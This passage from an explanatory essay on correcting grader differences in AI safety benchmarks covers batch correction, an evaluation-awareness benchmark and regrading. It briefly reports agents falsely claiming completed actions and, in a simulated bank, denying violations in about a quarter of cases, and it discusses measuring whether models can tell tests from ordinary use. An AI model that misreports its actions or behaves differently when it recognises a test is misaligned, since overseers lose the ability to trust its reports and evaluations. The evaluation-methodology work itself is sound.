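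A single constant can't correct every score if a grader's strictness depends on the quality of the response. On two of four English essay sets, the graders were harsher on stronger essays than on weaker ones, compared with human raters. Safety graders probably show a similar pattern. Strict and lenient graders disagree mainly on borderline responses, so a model with few of them loses less than the assumed 8 points when the strict grader marks it. Working in log-odds reduces this problem for models with a low share of unsafe responses, but doesn't solve it if two models have the same share and different numbers of borderline responses.

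### Batch correction in genomics

Biologists have long made such corrections. Laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in batches of samples, and the date or machine can shift the readings more than the disease under study does. ComBat, published by Johnson, Li and Rabinovic in 2007, estimates how much each batch shifts and stretches the readings for each gene. It shrinks these estimates towards their average across genes, then removes the estimated effects from the data. A benchmark with three hazard categories and two graders has far fewer estimates to pool than a study of thousands of genes.

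If models are spread unevenly over batches, removing the batch averages also removes part of the real difference between them. Suppose model B in the overlapping example were truly 5 points less safe than A. Subtracting each grader's average from its marks would leave a gap of only 1.8 points, since the strict grader's average is high partly because of B.

ComBat has an option to protect the group difference while it estimates the batch effects. In 2016, Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig warned that using it can create false confidence when the design is unbalanced. The adjusted data look as if no batches had existed, so later analyses don't account for the uncertainty in the adjustment. Here, the correct standard error of the within-grader gap is about 2.6 points, but an analyst who adjusted the marks and then treated them as 1,000 ordinary responses per model would calculate about 1.5. If the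 two models were equally safe, she would falsely find a difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%. She can avoid this by keeping the grader term in the final analysis and publishing the standard errors from that analysis, rather than a cleaned dataset that others will treat as raw.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method in AI safety. It measures how well models can tell a safety test from ordinary use by showing them transcripts of both. The transcripts of ordinary use came from several models, so a model's rank could depend on which models wrote the transcripts it was shown. In a crossed test of six models as both writers and readers, the writer accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the readers' verdicts, and every reader found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like ordinary use. Having the tested model rewrite up to the last nine messages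 of each conversation did not remove the effect.

Li and colleagues' correction standardises the scores within each combination of writer family and conversation type, rescales them to match the scores for the tested model's own family, and then averages them with the original scores, giving the corrected scores a weight of 10%. They chose a low weight because some of the groups are small. The correction brought the results for six models closer to those from own-family transcripts, but at that weight it can remove only about a tenth of a shift between writers. They prefer to use transcripts from the tested model's own family where enough exist. This is suitable for testing whether a model recognises its own tests, but it means that each model sees different transcripts. To rank models as detectors, an evaluator would do better to show them all the same transcripts, as the crossed test did.

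### Regrading, rerunning or declining to rank

Regrading is usually the cheapest way to fully remove the effect of differences between graders. In the overlapping example, the evaluator could have the lenient grader mark the 1,000 responses it has not seen. Both models would then score 10%, and the standard error of the gap would fall from 2.6 to 1.3 points because every response would contribute to a direct comparison. The result might not hold for other graders.

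This works only if the evaluator kept the right records. For agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can say that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A new grader that sees only stored transcripts can't check whether such a claim is true. In Huyut's simulated bank, the agent denied what it had done in about a quarter of violations. So the evaluator needs to save the final state of the environment, or at least a record of every change the agent made.

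Regrading can't fix responses that were damaged when they were generated, for example because a provider cut model A's answers short or a memory limit stopped its agent halfway. That requires a new run, which may no longer be possible. METR estimated time horizons on its new set of tasks for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, METR had run the new tasks on its old system before the models were withdrawn. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to one grader between the grading of the Portuguese and English essays. Evaluators who expect to need anchors for several years should therefore include some open models they can run themselves.

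When none of these corrections is possible, the evaluator can publish separate rankings for each connected group of models and state how large a difference in conditions would reverse the order between groups. In the example with one grader per model, A is safer unless the strict grader is more than 8 points stricter than the other. Two versions of GPT in the *MUSE* comparison differed by 7.4 points on identical responses, so a difference of 8 points between graders is plausible and the evaluator should not rank A above B. If A and B had differed by 30 points, with the same two kinds of grader, she could reasonably have ranked A above B.
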